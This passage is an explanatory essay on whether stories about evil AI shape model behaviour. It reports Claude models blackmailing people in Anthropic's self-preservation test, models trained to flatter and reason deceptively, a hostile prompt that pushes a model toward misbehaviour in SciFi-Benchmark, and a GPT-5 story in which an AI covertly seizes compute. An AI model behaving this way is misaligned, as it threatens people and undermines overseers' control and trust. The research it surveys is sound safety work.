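The first result is surprising, because the training examples closely resemble the test and the AI behaves well in all of them. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The conversations about users' dilemmas were the most efficient, using about 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the larger set of explanations. They were also much less like the test, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to it.

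In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's rules. They gave a second model the same later training without the stories. The first model misbehaved significantly less, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other behaviors tested.

These experiments show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, but they don't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to vary the number of hostile AIs in the original training text and see whether the blackmail rate changed. The advice conversations also count against a simple version of the theory, since they removed nearly all the misbehaviour without using any stories.

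Anthropic's public statement was cautious too. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which the company says "we believe" the source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That could include news articles and warnings from safety researchers as well as novels. The Next Web described this text as Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, but Kutasov and colleagues mention neither. The Next Web also doubted that the explanation was complete.

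The Next Web also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of zero doesn't guarantee that Opus 4.5 is safe. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work and don't know whether the methods will keep working on more capable models or at other companies.

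### Experiments with text about AI

Other researchers have come closer to testing the cause. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When asked to reply as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin's replies. A model can therefore learn how to behave from a description of an AI, and stories also contain such descriptions.

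In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models on documents claiming that Claude cheats to get a higher score in training, and others on documents claiming that it doesn't. The first group became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst effects.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of how text about AI affects the models trained on it. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the amount of text about AI behaviour in their training data. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs led to noticeably more misbehaviour, while adding ones about well-behaved AIs reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

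This makes Anthropic's hypothesis considerably more plausible, because Tice and colleagues directly changed the suspected cause. However, their models were small, and their specially written documents may have a stronger effect than the novels and forum posts that models are normally trained on. Nobody has measured how much of Claude's blackmail came from fiction.

The results also weaken one of Eden's arguments. He dismissed hostile machines partly because he thought human traits such as malice would have to appear in them spontaneously. That was a reasonable objection in 2016, but a language model can learn something that looks like malice from human-written training text, and it can send a threatening email without feeling any ill will.

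### Questions from 824 works

Science fiction can also supply tests for AI models. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list 824 books, films, series and scientific works in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision. The model then turned those decisions into 9,056 questions with good and bad answers. In one question, Skynet is about to launch a nuclear strike and has to choose what to do next. People judged the answers to 51 of the questions, and the researchers used the answers the judges agreed on.

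| Who decides | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| The robots and AIs in the original works | 21.2% |
| A current model | 79.4% |
| The same model with written rules drawn from the fiction | 95.8% |
| The model when a prompt tries to make it misbehave | 23.3% |
| The model with such a prompt and the rules | 92.3% |

The fictional machines scored low mostly because a robot that always made the right decision would give a writer little to build a plot from. The fourth result is more worrying, because a hostile prompt was enough to make the model nearly as bad as the machines in the stories.

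The language model wrote the questions from its memory of the works, which is sometimes wrong. For example, it wrote that Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, when Skynet regards humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors don't matter much, because an invented dilemma can be as difficult as an accurate one. That is true for a test of ethics, but the errors make the figure for the original machines less reliable.

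Some of the rules also repeat conflicts from the fiction. One rule, which the model derived from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense." Skynet could claim its attack complied with this rule, because its operators were trying to shut it down.

A model can do well on these questions and still behave badly when it has the power to act, so the questions can't replace a test like the one for blackmail.

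### Stories written by AI

Four years before Anthropic published its explanation, Branwen's story about Clippy anticipated the idea that a model might imitate a fictional villain. Models have since begun to write takeover stories themselves. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, one user asked it for a short story about the singularity and edited its first reply line by line. He estimated that he changed only 12–15% of the text.

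In the story, a technician on the night shift at a data centre gets an alert at 02:11 about a program that is using idle chips. The program has been trading on the markets to pay for more computing time. It tells the staff that it is in a "self-accelerating loop" and assures them that this is safe. Many of these details resemble other stories. Clippy also acts at night and buys its first chips with money from the internet, and the alert comes three minutes before the time Skynet wakes up. The program is called Sable, like the machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

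Readers disagreed about its quality. One thought it at least as important as *AI 2027* and wondered whether it might help bring about the events it describes, while another found it predictable and "averaged out". We might expect predictable writing from a model trained on many stories about the same event. A new takeover story from such a model is weak evidence about the future, because it mostly recombines what people have already imagined.

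Later models may be trained on these stories, and Anthropic has deliberately used stories in training. Language models wrote the stories for its experiments. One set contained about 12,000 stories of roughly 2,500 tokens each, many of them about difficult conversations with users. They describe an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with criticism of itself and stays calm. Adding them to the other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

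An article in The Next Web raises the concern that the internet produces stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write stories about good AI, but the number of stories may not matter much. Anthropic's 12,000 stories contain about 30 million tokens, which is 0.0003% of a 10-trillion-token training set. They can still have a large effect because the model is trained on them in concentrated form after its original training. Writers therefore probably don't need to give up AI villains for the sake of AI safety. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories makes them work, and say that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.
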